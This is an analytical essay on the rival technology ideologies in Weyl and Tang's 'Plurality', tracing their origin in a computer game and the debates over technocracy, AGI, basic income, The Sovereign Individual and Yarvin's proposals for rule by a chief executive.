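# Synthetic Technocracy and Corporate Libertarianism: The Rival Ideologies in Weyl and Tang's "Plurality"

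## The three ideologies and where the classification came from

Synthetic technocracy and corporate libertarianism are two ideologies about the future of technology. Their names come from a computer game, and the economist Glen Weyl applied them to real political camps in 2022. In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang (2024) present both as rivals to their own position, which they call digital democracy or Plurality. Weyl founded a research group at Microsoft and RadicalxChange, the organisation that published the book. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. Dozens of co-authors worked with them openly on the code-sharing site GitHub, and nobody holds copyright in the text. On the book's website, Weyl and Tang place their path between "the extremes of techno-libertarianism and centralized AI governance".

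Synthetic technocracy is the view that AI will eventually outdo people at nearly all work, and that the job of politics is to control it and share the abundance it creates. Corporate libertarianism is the view that cryptography and markets can and should replace governments and other collective bodies, leaving individuals to deal with one another by contract. Digital democracy is the view that technology should help diverse, overlapping groups cooperate and govern themselves.

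### From a debate at Stanford to a computer game

People were associating AI and cryptocurrency with different politics before the book appeared. On 31 January 2018 the venture capitalist Peter Thiel debated LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman at Stanford University. During a discussion of centralisation and decentralisation in technology and politics, Thiel said, "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist" (Stanford News, *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics*, 2018). He explained his reasoning more fully in a later talk (Mind Matters, *Peter Thiel at COSM*, 2021). He said that people readily accept that cryptocurrency is vaguely libertarian but never conclude that AI is communist because it is centralised.

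Weyl encountered the sentence "If AI is communist, crypto is libertarian" in Thiel's preface to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1990s book in which James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg forecast the collapse of nation states. In *Sovereign Nonsense*, a hostile review dated 18 January, Weyl (2022) quoted it as an admission that the supposed forecast was a political programme. His larger complaint was that people who believe history is heading somewhere regardless stop asking whether they ought to help it along. He closed by pointing to visions of technology beyond Thiel's two and named Tang's digital democracy as his favourite, so the review already contained the three-way division, though without its labels.

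The labels followed a month later, when Weyl (2022), in *Political Ideologies for the 21st Century*, took them from *Civilization VI*, a strategy game in which the player leads a people from prehistory into the future and chooses its form of government. According to Civilization Wiki, the game's modern era offers Fascism, Communism and Democracy. The *Gathering Storm* expansion adds a later tier with Synthetic Technocracy, Corporate Libertarianism and Digital Democracy. Each has bonuses and a penalty, which reduces tourism for the first, science for the second and combat strength for the third. The sequence fits Weyl's view that only ideologies with a coherent picture of technology will thrive in this century, as fascism, communism and democracy did in the last.

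Weyl borrowed little from the game beyond the names. Civilopedia's *Synthetic Technocracy* describes government by experts, some of them not human, with full state control of politics and the economy. Weyl's version centers on the end of scarcity and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive work. The game's text mentions neither. Civilopedia's *Corporate Libertarianism* describes people taking part in politics through corporate identities while the state does little more than enforce contracts. It does not mention cryptography, which is central to Weyl's account. Civilopedia is also less favorable than Weyl to the third option, Digital Democracy. Its entry for the reform that unlocks Digital Democracy warns of tyrannical majorities, bots and fake news. The game therefore provides no evidence that the classification fits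 actual movements, so that evidence has to come from Weyl's descriptions of them.

### The essay of 2022 and the chapter of 2024

In the essay, Weyl described the three camps more than he argued a case, and he used the same headings for each. He said openly which camp was his and tried to describe the other two in terms their members would accept. He expected most people to fall somewhere between the three.

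Weyl and Tang use the classification again in the *Plurality* chapter *A Widening Gulf*, where they concede that the game's names are "a bit awkward" and shorten two of them to "Technocracy" and "Libertarianism". The short names are more convenient but also more misleading, because both words already have older and broader meanings. Technocracy is the general idea that trained experts should decide policy, and libertarianism is a political philosophy that developed independently of cryptography. The table lists some of the essay's headings beside the people named in the chapter.

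| | Synthetic technocracy | Corporate libertarianism | Digital democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values (2022) | Optimisation, abundance, rationality, economic equality | Individualism, freedom, entrepreneurship, exit | Pluralism, deliberation, participation, voice |
| Site of sovereignty (2022) | Global humanity or nation states | Individuals, companies, tightly aligned communities | Intersecting social groups, old and new |
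| Texts (2022) | Bostrom, *Superintelligence*; Altman, "Moore's Law for Everything" | *The Sovereign Individual*; Thiel, *Zero to One* | Lanier, *Who Owns the Future?*; Posner and Weyl, *Radical Markets* |
| Leading figures (2022) | Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stuart Russell, Reid Hoffman | Peter Thiel, Balaji Srinivasan, Marc Andreessen, Curtis Yarvin | Audrey Tang, Jaron Lanier, Danielle Allen, Glen Weyl |
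| Model cases (2022) | Singapore, China, GPT-3, South Korea | The cryptoeconomy, Hong Kong before 2017 | Estonia, Taiwan, Wikipedia |
| People named (2024) | Altman, Hoffman, Elon Musk ("until recently"), Jack Ma, Yu Yongding | Thiel, Yarvin, Srinivasan, Davidson and Rees-Mogg | No matching list |

"Exit" and "voice" in the first row are the two classic responses to a failing institution. "Exit" means leaving it, and "voice" means staying and trying to change it.

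Some of the changes are substantive. Yudkowsky and Russell, both known for warning that advanced AI could escape human control, drop out of the account of synthetic technocracy, and Musk and several Chinese names come in. Yet the chapter puts more weight on control than the essay did. In 2022 Weyl wrote that synthetic technocrats look for technical solutions to the dangers of AGI; the 2024 chapter adds that they want strong and often centralised control over who may use it. This addition makes the ideology look much more authoritarian and helps it fit the chapter's scheme. Andreessen disappears from the libertarian side, although a line from his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" opens the chapter. Digital democracy no longer has its own profile, because the rest of the book describes it. The chapter therefore presents only the other two positions and their critics, and readers can't compare all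 three heading by heading as they could in the essay.

### The narrow corridor

The 2024 classification is based on an idea from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argued in *The Narrow Corridor* that free societies exist in a narrow space between social collapse and authoritarianism. Weyl and Tang think information technology is narrowing that space from both sides, and they sort the pressures into two kinds.

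Weyl and Tang label the first kind "anti-social". It covers social media, cryptography and some financial technology, which in their view loosen the social fabric, deepen polarisation, weaken law enforcement and put markets beyond the reach of democratic government. One of their examples is flexible online work, which opened jobs to people whom ordinary labour markets served badly, but made work more precarious because no matching unions or labour rules developed. Another is cryptocurrencies, which have been used for speculation, fraud and tax evasion.

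The second kind is "centralizing". Machine learning improves with data and capital, so those who already have the most of both benefit most, and a small group of engineers can end up setting the rules for billions of users. Governments also benefit. Russian authorities, for example, used facial recognition to identify protesters and detain them later, which is cheaper and safer for a regime than confronting a crowd.

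A later chapter of *Plurality*, *Living in a ⿻ World*, identifies synthetic technocracy as the threat on the corridor's centralising side and corporate libertarianism as the threat on its anti-social side. (The symbol, two overlapping squares, is the book's sign for Plurality.) Weyl and Tang compare the corridor to the "edge of chaos" in complexity theory. Many physical and biological systems are rigid when some quantity, such as heat or the mutation rate, is low, and random when it is high. They develop intricate, lifelike structures only near the point of transition. The comparison is suggestive, but Weyl and Tang name no such quantity for a society, so it gives no further reason to believe the corridor exists.

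Some technologies are hard to classify. *Plurality* lists social media as anti-social but acknowledges that the two threats overlap here, since a few companies run the largest platforms centrally and use AI to hold their users' attention. It also lists misaligned AI, the synthetic technocrats' main worry, among the anti-social dangers, on the grounds that a fragmented society could not organise itself to deal with it, which is close to the technocrats' own case for control. A footnote concedes that disruption can help democracy where a state is fragile or authoritarian. In Nigeria's #EndSARS protests of 2020, for example, young people used social media, financial apps and cryptocurrency to challenge state institutions. So whether a technology pushes a country out of the corridor seems to depend on where in the corridor the country already is.

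### Technology as something societies choose

The classification matters largely because Weyl and Tang think technology can develop in more than one direction. This is their answer to the claim of inevitability in *The Sovereign Individual*, which Weyl had attacked. They compare directions of technology to ideologies. A society cannot adopt just any ideology, since some arrangements do not work and others need particular historical conditions, but people can still choose among several. Weyl and Tang argue that technology has a similar number of workable clusters, and that societies choose among them mainly through what they fund.

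Weyl and Tang offer several kinds of evidence. Science fiction imagines very different futures and has inspired some of what engineers have built. Historians and sociologists of science have long stressed that much of technology could have developed differently. Today, China uses digital technology for surveillance, while Taiwan and Estonia use it for digital government. The most concrete evidence is financial. In the decade before the book, venture capitalists invested heavily in AI and "web3" (services built on blockchains), which Weyl and Tang trace to earlier decisions by public funders of research. They add that enthusiasm has failed to predict outcomes before. In the 1980s, many people expected an AI revolution, but the personal computer defined the decade.

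This supports a modest version of the claim better than a strong one. Novels show what people can imagine, but not whether they can build it. The contrast between China and Taiwan shows that governments can use similar tools differently, but leaves open how far anyone can steer invention. The 1980s are ambiguous too, since AI may have lost to the personal computer simply because it was too hard at the time. In the same chapter, Weyl and Tang write that the perceived race in AI presses every society to accept concentrated control of information to compete. If so, a single country has less choice than the comparison with ideologies suggests, and changing direction would take agreement among rivals.

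### The view from which both rivals are judged

*Why I Am a Pluralist* (Weyl, 2022), published a week before the essay on ideologies, supplies a standard for choosing digital democracy. It defines pluralism as a social philosophy that recognises and promotes "the flourishing of and cooperation between a diversity of sociocultural groups/systems". Institutionally, this means that groups matter in themselves, not only because they serve their members' interests, and that no one group, whether the nation or humanity at large, stands at the centre. The definition also includes a claim about knowledge, that no single rational method or scheme of merit can pick out the best social order. Weyl already described the leading technologies in these terms, associating AI as people usually imagine it with "totalism" and web3 with "atomism".

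Weyl saw that the bare definition is too broad. Under Mussolini, the statistician Corrado Gini designed a system of representation by industry to replace the national parliament, and that system also gives standing to groups. Weyl therefore added that the set of groups must be able to change, that groups must answer to their members, and that they should look for common goals.

The underlying account of the person comes from Georg Simmel, an early twentieth-century German sociologist whom Weyl and Tang discuss in the *Connected Society* chapter of *Plurality*. Simmel argued that people in a small isolated community spend their lives within one circle of kin, which largely defines who they are. In a city, they work with one circle, worship with another and campaign with a third. The more circles they belong to, the less likely anyone else is to have exactly the same combination, so on this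 view people become individuals by belonging to many groups at once.

A nurse in Chicago might be a Catholic, a union member and a campaigner for a cleaner river. An individualist would describe her as a person with preferences and contracts who can change employer, church or city when a better offer comes along, while someone who sees society as a single whole would describe her as one citizen among millions, whose needs a good enough system could work out and meet. For Simmel, both descriptions leave out the combination of groups that makes her this particular person. She belongs to both her union and her parish, which may disagree about how her hospital should be run. Which minority she belongs to also depends on the group: *Plurality* points out that about 23 per cent of Americans are Catholic, while only about 6 per cent of Catholics are American. If the hospital were to close a ward,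 a pluralist would want the union, the parish and the neighbourhood to have a say as groups, in addition to what their members say as customers or voters.

In *Plurality*'s *What is ⿻?*, Weyl and Tang call the error both rivals share "monist atomism", the belief that the social world consists of individuals and one whole, with nothing fundamental in between. On this view, the rivals differ only over how much authority individuals and the whole should each have. A defender of either ideology could accept Simmel's account of how people come by their identities and still reject the further claim that groups should hold a share of power. A synthetic technocrat might say that a guaranteed income would give the nurse more time for all her circles, and a corporate libertarian might say that her freedom to leave keeps those circles accountable. Weyl therefore has to argue separately for giving groups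 power.

Part of Weyl's argument comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for things like auctions and voting. One such rule measures support for a proposal by adding the square roots of the number of tokens each person gives, then squaring the total. A thousand people giving one token each then produce 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, units of support, as much as one person giving a million tokens. Only 1,000 of that million comes from the tokens, and the rest comes from pairing each supporter with every other. Weyl adopts a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, to reduce the amount added by pairs who are socially close, so that agreement across groups outweighs agreement among the same number of people within one group. If the thousand supporters were so close that their pairings added nothing, their support would fall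 to 1,000, while a thousand strangers would keep the full million.

Weyl acknowledges that such a rule gives close-knit people a reason to hide their ties. He replies that groups would also gain from showing them, because a recognised group would win control over its own affairs, and he hopes the two incentives would roughly cancel out.

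## Synthetic technocracy and the case against it

### Abundance, redistribution and control

Synthetic technocracy rests on the forecast that AGI will outdo people so generally that human thinking, individual or collective, would have "little measurable utility", as *Plurality* puts it. Its adherents reason that if machines can do all the work, material goods could become so cheap that scarcity ends, at least in principle. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls this "Moore's Law for Everything", after the long trend for computing power to get cheaper. The new wealth might go to the few people who own and direct the machines, so the state would have to redistribute it, usually through a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Machines this capable could also escape human control and threaten human survival, so someone would have to restrict access to them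 and make sure that they carry out human wishes faithfully.

Weyl and Tang associate a wide range of people with synthetic technocracy. In Silicon Valley they name Altman and his mentor Reid Hoffman. In China they cite the entrepreneur Jack Ma, the economist Yu Yongding and the government's official AI plan, which they say relies heavily on the Marxist idea of central planning. They call *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about life in a "solved world", perhaps the purest expression of the view. They also credit Andrew Yang's political campaigns with bringing the view into the American mainstream, and find milder versions of it in commentators such as Ezra Klein and Noah Smith.

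Vitalik Buterin's summary of synthetic technocracy is harsher than the chapter's account. *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024) describes a mechanism run by "a combination of AI and a small human elite" that produces abundance and gives everyone a share, while political input from everyone else counts as unimportant. The chapter says only that wealth may concentrate in a small group and that control would often be centralised. Buterin makes the exclusion of the public part of the definition, whereas Weyl and Tang have to show that synthetic technocracy leads to it. A politician who wanted an elected parliament to tax AI companies, pay out a basic income and license the most dangerous models would fit the chapter's description but not Buterin's.

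### Why abundance might not be enough

Much of the argument that such a system would concentrate power is older than the book. In 2020 Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published an essay called "AI Is an Ideology, Not a Technology". *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), a Harvard discussion paper that Weyl co-wrote, developed the idea. It argues that tools such as neural networks cannot define AI, because statisticians and others used them for years with little interest in AI's goals. According to the paper, AI is defined in practice by the aims in the leading laboratories' mission statements, which are to build machines that match and then surpass people, and that work independently of them. The paper does not object to the tools themselves and describes many of them as useful.

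Siddarth and colleagues argue that these aims concentrate power even if nobody intends it. A laboratory that measures success by what a machine achieves on its own has reason to put more money into the machine and involve fewer people in making it. Their main example is Microsoft's investment of $1 billion in a single year, through OpenAI, in the language model GPT-3. OpenAI had about 150 employees, so this came to nearly $7 million per employee. They estimate that Soviet investment in 1975 was roughly the same per employee of Gosplan, the state planning agency. The comparison is limited because the ratio measures how much money each employee directed, not how much their decisions affected other people. A small investment fund would also have a high ratio, but Gosplan planned a whole economy.

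An episode from June 2026 is better evidence of reach. Weyl, Evans and White report in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) that the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer within hours. Weyl and colleagues also explain how AI can shift power within a state. The effort of building legal cases used to limit how many people officials could pursue at once. AI removes much of that effort, and the executive benefits most because it already runs investigations and enforcement. Courts and legislatures lose power unless they acquire comparable tools.

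A basic income would share out the proceeds of AI without changing who runs it. Siddarth and colleagues also doubt the redistribution would ever happen, and think promising it weakens the will for political reform. Nobody can yet know whether governments could tax the owners of AGI, but the objection about power holds even if they could. Suppose AI took over the Chicago nurse's work and a basic income replaced her salary. She could buy what she bought before, and she would have more time for her parish and her river campaign. But her union could no longer threaten a strike, because the hospital would not need its members' labour. Her income would depend on political decisions that she could influence mainly as one voter among millions. A synthetic technocrat could answer that democracies already settle taxes and pensions by voting. That is a good answer where voters control the government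 and the government can control the AI companies, but a poor one in China, where voters do not control the government.

Weyl and Tang's remaining objection concerns knowledge and values. In the chapter *Living in a ⿻ World*, *Plurality* describes synthetic technocracy as the hope for one vast, rational planning system with "unbiased" answers to every economic and social problem. They argue that such a system would at best hide the differences between groups and at worst erase them. They draw partly on research on science, which found that mostly independent teams using varied methods tend to produce more reliable knowledge than centralised communities in which the same people collaborate repeatedly. This is evidence against relying on one system but not against AI as such, since a technocrat could run many different systems and compare their results.

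The objection about values is harder to answer. If the nurse's union and her parish want different things from the hospital, more computing power will not reveal which of them is right, and anyone who presents a machine's answer as unbiased is hiding a choice between them. However, the description of a single planner fits Chinese state planning much better than Altman or Hoffman. A basic income gives people money to spend as they like, so markets still determine what firms produce.

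### The dispute over technocracy, 2019 to 2021

Weyl had already used the argument about knowledge against technocracy in the older, broader sense. The dispute that followed took place before *Plurality* and the classification existed.

In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) described technocrats as people who want experts to optimise social outcomes by formal methods while the public judges only the results. He argued that every formal model leaves something out, and that experts tend to leave out what people like themselves never experience. If outsiders can object only to results, no one corrects the model until after the disaster. In Ukraine in the early 1930s, Soviet leaders distrusted early warnings of famine as nationalist deception and often punished those who gave them, which discouraged further warnings until it was too late to prevent millions of deaths. Weyl also observed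 that experts communicate with one another through papers and conversations rather than votes and "likes", which suggests that they know how little information votes and likes convey. He wanted designers to sacrifice some precision for "legibility", meaning that outsiders can understand a design well enough to criticise it.

Weyl extended the argument to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If no small community can write down everything that matters, none can specify a good AI either. He compared the project to asking how to make a "genius dictator" serve the public, when most supporters of democracy would rather not have a dictator. This is a strong objection to anyone who hopes to put such a system in charge, but a weaker one to researchers who expect somebody to build one regardless and see alignment as a precaution.

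Weyl aimed much of his criticism at the rationalists, an online community interested in sound reasoning and the risks of AI. In January 2021 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, one of the community's best-known writers, replied in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He complained that people use the word "technocracy" only for failures, even though mandatory vaccination and school desegregation also imposed expert decisions on hostile populations and went well. He also argued that Weyl's examples of failed technocracy did not fit Weyl's own definition. Robert Moses, who remade much of New York, had no formal training in planning, and Oscar Niemeyer designed Brasília without first testing a planned village against a control village.

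Alexander thought that Weyl had packed five separate questions into one word:

- Does a plan come from above, or did the arrangement evolve from below?
- Does a fixed mechanism decide, or does human judgment?
- Is power autocratic or democratic?
- Does expert or popular opinion carry more weight?
- Do the planners consult the people affected?

The question about mechanisms interested Alexander most, and he defended them as a guard against bias. In the 1920s, he wrote, American college deans thought admission by test let in too many Jews, so they switched to judging the whole applicant. A formula can discriminate too, but only crudely, and anyone can inspect it. He also cited research in which a statistical rule diagnosed psychosis more accurately than doctors, and doctors who could consult the rule usually still did worse than the rule alone. Diagnosis is a favourable case for mechanisms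 because researchers can check the answers. Alexander admitted he did not know whether the result carried over to social decisions.

Weyl replied in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy* (2021), conceding that his grasp of the facts and of the rationalists' beliefs was limited or wrong in places. He pointed out that he was best known as a mechanism designer and had meant the essay partly as self-criticism. But he maintained that calling something a "mechanism" is how one group claims that its own way of reasoning is uniquely unbiased. He also disputed two of Alexander's examples, arguing that decades of activism lay behind desegregation and that the country that handled the pandemic best was Taiwan, where Tang had set out to do things differently from Silicon Valley. Alexander answered that Soviet communism also had a popular revolution behind it, which did not make collective farms any less technocratic.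 He worried that "technocracy" was a loose enough term for Weyl to apply it to any expert project he disliked and withhold it from any he liked.

Applying Alexander's five questions to the two disputed cases shows where he and Weyl were talking past each other.

| Question | School desegregation | Taiwan's pandemic response |
|---|---|---|
| Above or below? | A court order from above, after decades of activism from below | Government policy, with help from civic technologists |
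| Mechanism or judgment? | Judgment: judges interpreted the constitution | Mostly judgment, expressed in clear and simple rules |
| Autocratic or democratic? | Unelected judges within a democracy | An elected government |
| Expert or popular opinion? | Legal experts, with a mass movement on their side and local majorities against them | Officials led and worked to keep public trust |
| Affected people consulted? | Black families had campaigned for it; hostile white communities had to comply | Volunteers helped to check rumours, and online maps showed where to find masks |

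Desegregation came from above, as Alexander said, though with the support from below that Weyl described. Strange Loop Canon's *On Scott contra Weyl* adds that the judges made a moral decision about equality rather than weighing costs against benefits, so the case falls outside Weyl's definition of technocracy. Taiwan supports Weyl's claim that a government can lead and still involve the public, but it does not address Alexander's argument that governments should sometimes overrule private choices. Neither case involved a mechanism competing with human judgment, so neither settles the question Alexander cared about most.

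Two readers who commented below Alexander's answer offered a more relevant case. One had written software for the Florida Senate to draw electoral districts in 2012, when a new rule in the state constitution required compact districts. The rule hampered partisan legislators who tried to evade it, and the state's supreme court threw out their plan. The other reader had worked with similar software and pointed out that somebody must still make political choices, such as whether to count non-citizens and prisoners. Alexander and Weyl are therefore both partly right, because a mechanism can obstruct abuse without being neutral.

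Some rationalists accused Weyl himself of technocracy. *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat*, a forum post, attacks a Covid plan from Harvard that Weyl signed in 2020. According to the post, the plan's key points called for a large testing and tracing bureaucracy, claimed an emerging consensus and left out masks, vaccines and scientific trials. A commenter replied that the full document called for faster vaccine research, gave masks some support and discussed local organisation at length. The post is therefore better evidence of the plan's priorities than of Weyl's beliefs.

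Weyl has more trouble meeting his own standard of legibility. He wrote in 2019 that most of his work, including *Radical Markets*, was in "a quite technocratic mode", and few voters could check the square-root funding rule he has since adopted. Alexander read Weyl's critique of a government auction of broadcasting frequencies fairly closely and still could not tell whether Weyl or the auction's designers were right. *On Scott contra Weyl* doubts that ordinary citizens want to be consulted on such matters, and argues that people trust experts because almost no design is both true to the world and easy to understand. If so, digital democracy will need trusted experts too.

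### Racing to AGI and trying to stop it

Alexander declined to discuss Weyl's remarks about AI, so the exchange did little to test the argument that matters most for synthetic technocracy. It is also hard to define synthetic technocracy in a way that usefully covers both the companies racing to build AGI and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalist writer who wants them stopped. Weyl's 2022 essay listed Yudkowsky and Altman together. Both men expect AI to surpass people and fear losing control of it. But Yudkowsky rejects the plan to build AGI and share out the proceeds, and enforcing a halt would take stricter central control than Altman has asked for. If the forecast defines synthetic technocracy, both men belong to it, but readers can infer little from the label about what either wants. If the plan defines it, Yudkowsky is an opponent. The 2024 chapter avoids the problem by leaving him out,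 although its definition still includes his fear of losing control of AI.

Opposition to AGI need not be technocratic either. In a Harvard policy brief, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all, which makes stopping it a question for the public. Siddarth and colleagues also saw the danger in the drive to exceed human abilities as fast as possible. On speed, they are closer to Yudkowsky than to the laboratories.

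Siddarth and colleagues avoided making AGI their target because they thought it too poorly defined to oppose. They had a point, since even OpenAI has used different definitions. Its mission statement defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work, while its agreement with Microsoft sets the threshold at $100 billion in profits, according to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) traces part of the disagreement to whether intelligence is one general ability, on which machines could overtake people in every area, or many abilities tied to particular settings.

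AI's capabilities are real, even if the threshold for AGI is vague. In November 2025 the Berkman Klein Center's summary of a talk by Weyl still referred to the "disappointing real-world performance" of artificial superintelligence. By July 2026 Weyl and colleagues were writing that AI's raw capability was advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern it, citing data from Anthropic on models that had begun to help build their own successors. Calling AGI an ideology is no longer plausible if that means a belief with little technology behind it. The word still fits the decision to aim at replacing people and the decision about who should own and direct the machines, because capability alone does not determine either one.

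People can worry about the pace of AI without being synthetic technocrats. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI capabilities were growing exponentially while policy and social institutions moved at their usual pace. Weyl and colleagues share much of that concern.

Tang also wants strong control of AI, which the chapter treats as a mark of synthetic technocracy. In Tang's imagined history of the future, people keep the most powerful systems "assistive, bounded, or under tight human stewardship", knowing that this will slow progress and that competitors will cheat. Wanting strict control therefore does not by itself make someone a synthetic technocrat, since the dispute is over who exercises that control and who can overrule them.

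### Weyl and Tang on superintelligence

Weyl and Tang have recently tried to redefine "superintelligence". In a November 2025 talk, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), Weyl argued that it has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies and religions, because these can do things that no individual can. His example was *kaizen*, the Japanese system in which factory workers learned enough about the whole production process to improve their own step. He said that AI cut off from people is dangerous because it lacks corrective feedback, and less useful because it has no place in how people work. In *We the People Are Truly the Superintelligence*, Tang (2026) wants AI "on tap, not on top". In an interview on archive.tw (2026), Tang contrasted Plurality with Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at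 the top.

This is a reasonable guide to designing AI, but it does not answer the synthetic technocrats' forecast. Bostrom could accept everything Weyl says about *kaizen* and still worry, because a machine may come to outperform a car company even if the company is more intelligent than any of its workers.

Weyl's practical proposal, which he, Evans and White call "reverse alignment", is to redesign institutions, skills and laws so that societies can use AI safely. This proposal does not depend on the redefinition. Tang presented a project of the same name with Tenzin Yangtso in August 2026, according to archive.tw's *Platform Originals* (2026). Weyl and his colleagues complain that Amodei's essay only lists the areas of society that need rethinking. Their own suggestions include permanent records of government decisions made with AI, and publicly available legal models that would let citizens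 challenge those decisions as quickly and cheaply as officials make them.

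## Corporate libertarianism and the case against it

### Cryptography, founders and exit

Corporate libertarians expect technology to free people from the state, whereas synthetic technocrats want a state strong enough to share out what machines produce. In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang define corporate libertarianism as the hope, or in some versions the forecast, that cryptography and network protocols will replace politics and leave individuals to trade in unregulated markets. Strong encryption lets people exchange messages that officials cannot read and hold digital money that nobody can spend without a secret key. A government that cannot see or seize wealth has trouble taxing it, and it can do little without tax revenue.

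Two further ideas turn this into a political programme. The first is that entrepreneurs, rather than voters, start new jurisdictions, such as floating "seasteads" or self-governing cities. The second is that people protect themselves from bad rulers by leaving. In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, Buterin describes the right to exit as almost the only protection against abuse that the ideology offers.

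Weyl and Tang group three different proposals under corporate libertarianism. The hero of *The Sovereign Individual* is a rich person who owes nothing to any country and buys protection like any other service. Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who used to write as Mencius Moldbug, wants companies to own countries and chief executives to rule them. Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, wants online communities with strong shared values to buy land and eventually win recognition as states. An objection to one proposal may not apply to the others. For example, it is fair to object to the sovereign individual that people need communities, but Srinivasan's proposal starts from that premise.

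Corporate libertarians reject national solidarity, and many mock religious and patriotic values, yet most of those who take part in politics side with the nationalist right. Weyl and Tang suggest two explanations. Both groups may dislike the same left-wing cultural values. Or the libertarians may be "accelerationists", who think nation states are doomed and welcome a nationalist backlash because it would hasten their collapse.

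Weyl's 2022 review of *The Sovereign Individual* treated the second explanation as the obvious one. He pointed out that Thiel, who admires the book, also funded Palantir, which sells surveillance technology to governments. That fits a plot to bring down the nation state, but it fits an ordinary interest in profit and influence at least as well, so *Plurality*'s more cautious wording is an improvement. Yarvin hardly needs explaining, since he objects to democracy and not to strong government.

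### The forecasts in *The Sovereign Individual*

Much of Weyl's review checks the book's predictions, which its admirers praise as prescient. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected Canada, Belgium and Italy to break up soon, and thought Canada's collapse would encourage secession in the American north-west. None of the three had broken up when Weyl wrote, 25 years later. Italy's Northern League, which was supposed to lead the north out of the country, had become a national party. The Canadian forecast was reasonable at the time, because Quebec's voters had rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995. But Davidson and Rees-Mogg were predicting a general trend, and Weyl observes that secession had been more common in the period when their theory held that centralised states were strongest.

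They also expected encryption to protect wealth so cheaply that only consumption taxes and flat taxes per person would survive. According to Weyl, governments in rich countries still collect about the same share of national income. He also looked at 24 rich countries and found no general change since 2005 in how much taxes and benefits reduce inequality. A likely reason is that encryption hides only some kinds of wealth. The Chicago nurse's hospital reports her wages, and the tax collector can find her house.

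Admirers most often cite Davidson and Rees-Mogg's prediction about digital money. The two thought nearly all transactions would soon run on private ledgers backed by gold bars. Bitcoin is not backed by gold, and its scarcity depends on the rules its users accept. Weyl also argued that digital currencies remained marginal. He put blockchain transactions at $1 billion to $15 billion a day, compared with roughly $1 trillion a day in foreign exchange trades involving the dollar.

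Those figures are almost five years old, so they cannot show how widely people use digital currencies in 2026. The comparison was rough even in 2022 because, as Weyl acknowledged, it left out trades made off the blockchain and all payments within countries. His contrast between gold and crypto is also too simple, since some companies issue "stablecoins" that they promise to redeem for dollars, and a few issue tokens backed by gold in vaults. Still, however large the market has become, a token that stands for a dollar spreads the use of a government's currency, while Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected digital money to displace such currencies.

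Weyl's charge that the forecast hides a political programme is stronger as a warning about how belief in inevitability affects people's judgement than as an argument against the forecast, because people with a programme sometimes carry it out. He compares Davidson and Rees-Mogg's book to *Das Kapital* in this respect. They largely concede that few people would like the world they describe, in which gangs and mafias might compete to sell protection.

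His remaining objection concerns public goods, which people can enjoy whether or not they have paid for them. If the nurse's campaign cleans up the river, everyone downstream benefits, including those who gave nothing. Each person therefore has a reason to let the others pay, and markets supply too little of such goods. Weyl thinks Davidson and Rees-Mogg missed this because they saw the state only as a seller of protection, and he finds the mistake especially galling in a book that celebrates the internet, which grew out of public investment. A libertarian could reply that a private city can charge its residents for parks and clean streets, but this doesn't work for goods that cities share, such as a river that may run through ten of them. Buterin (2022), in *What do I think about network states?*, agrees that private property alone cannot pay for public goods, though he is much friendlier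 to the libertarian project than Weyl is. Yarvin and Srinivasan both respond by bringing government back in a new form.

### Rule by a chief executive

In *Patchwork* (2008), Yarvin proposed replacing existing states with tens or hundreds of thousands of tiny countries. A joint-stock company would run each one without regard to its residents' opinions, and residents who disliked how their country was run could move. "The design is all 'exit,' no 'voice,'" he wrote, in a passage that the anarchist writer Carson quotes.

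The case for this rests on competition. An Econlib blog post (2009) on a similar proposal compares such a government to a Hilton hotel, which has little monopoly power over its guests because they can check out. The post also quotes the economist Pete Leeson's objection that an owner with a monopoly would make the most money by extorting his tenants and breaking his contracts with them. A Hilton guest can call the police if the manager locks the doors, but the manager of a sovereign company commands the police, so the hotel comparison does not answer this objection.

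According to Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Yarvin's early writings did include a further safeguard, a board of directors that could dismiss the ruler but that the ruler could not dismiss. Shareholders present another danger. Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch* points out that they can rewrite a company's constitution with a majority of shares under Delaware law, or with 75 per cent of the votes in Britain. A buyer with enough money could therefore change residents' rights at will, and residents would again have to rely on leaving.

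Yarvin has more recently given up even that. He now wants a single chief executive to rule the whole United States, and *Moldbug Sold Out* complains that he urges Donald Trump to act more like a dictator although Trump will never adopt the board. An unhappy resident of a patchwork might move a few miles, but an unhappy American would have to find another country willing to let her in.

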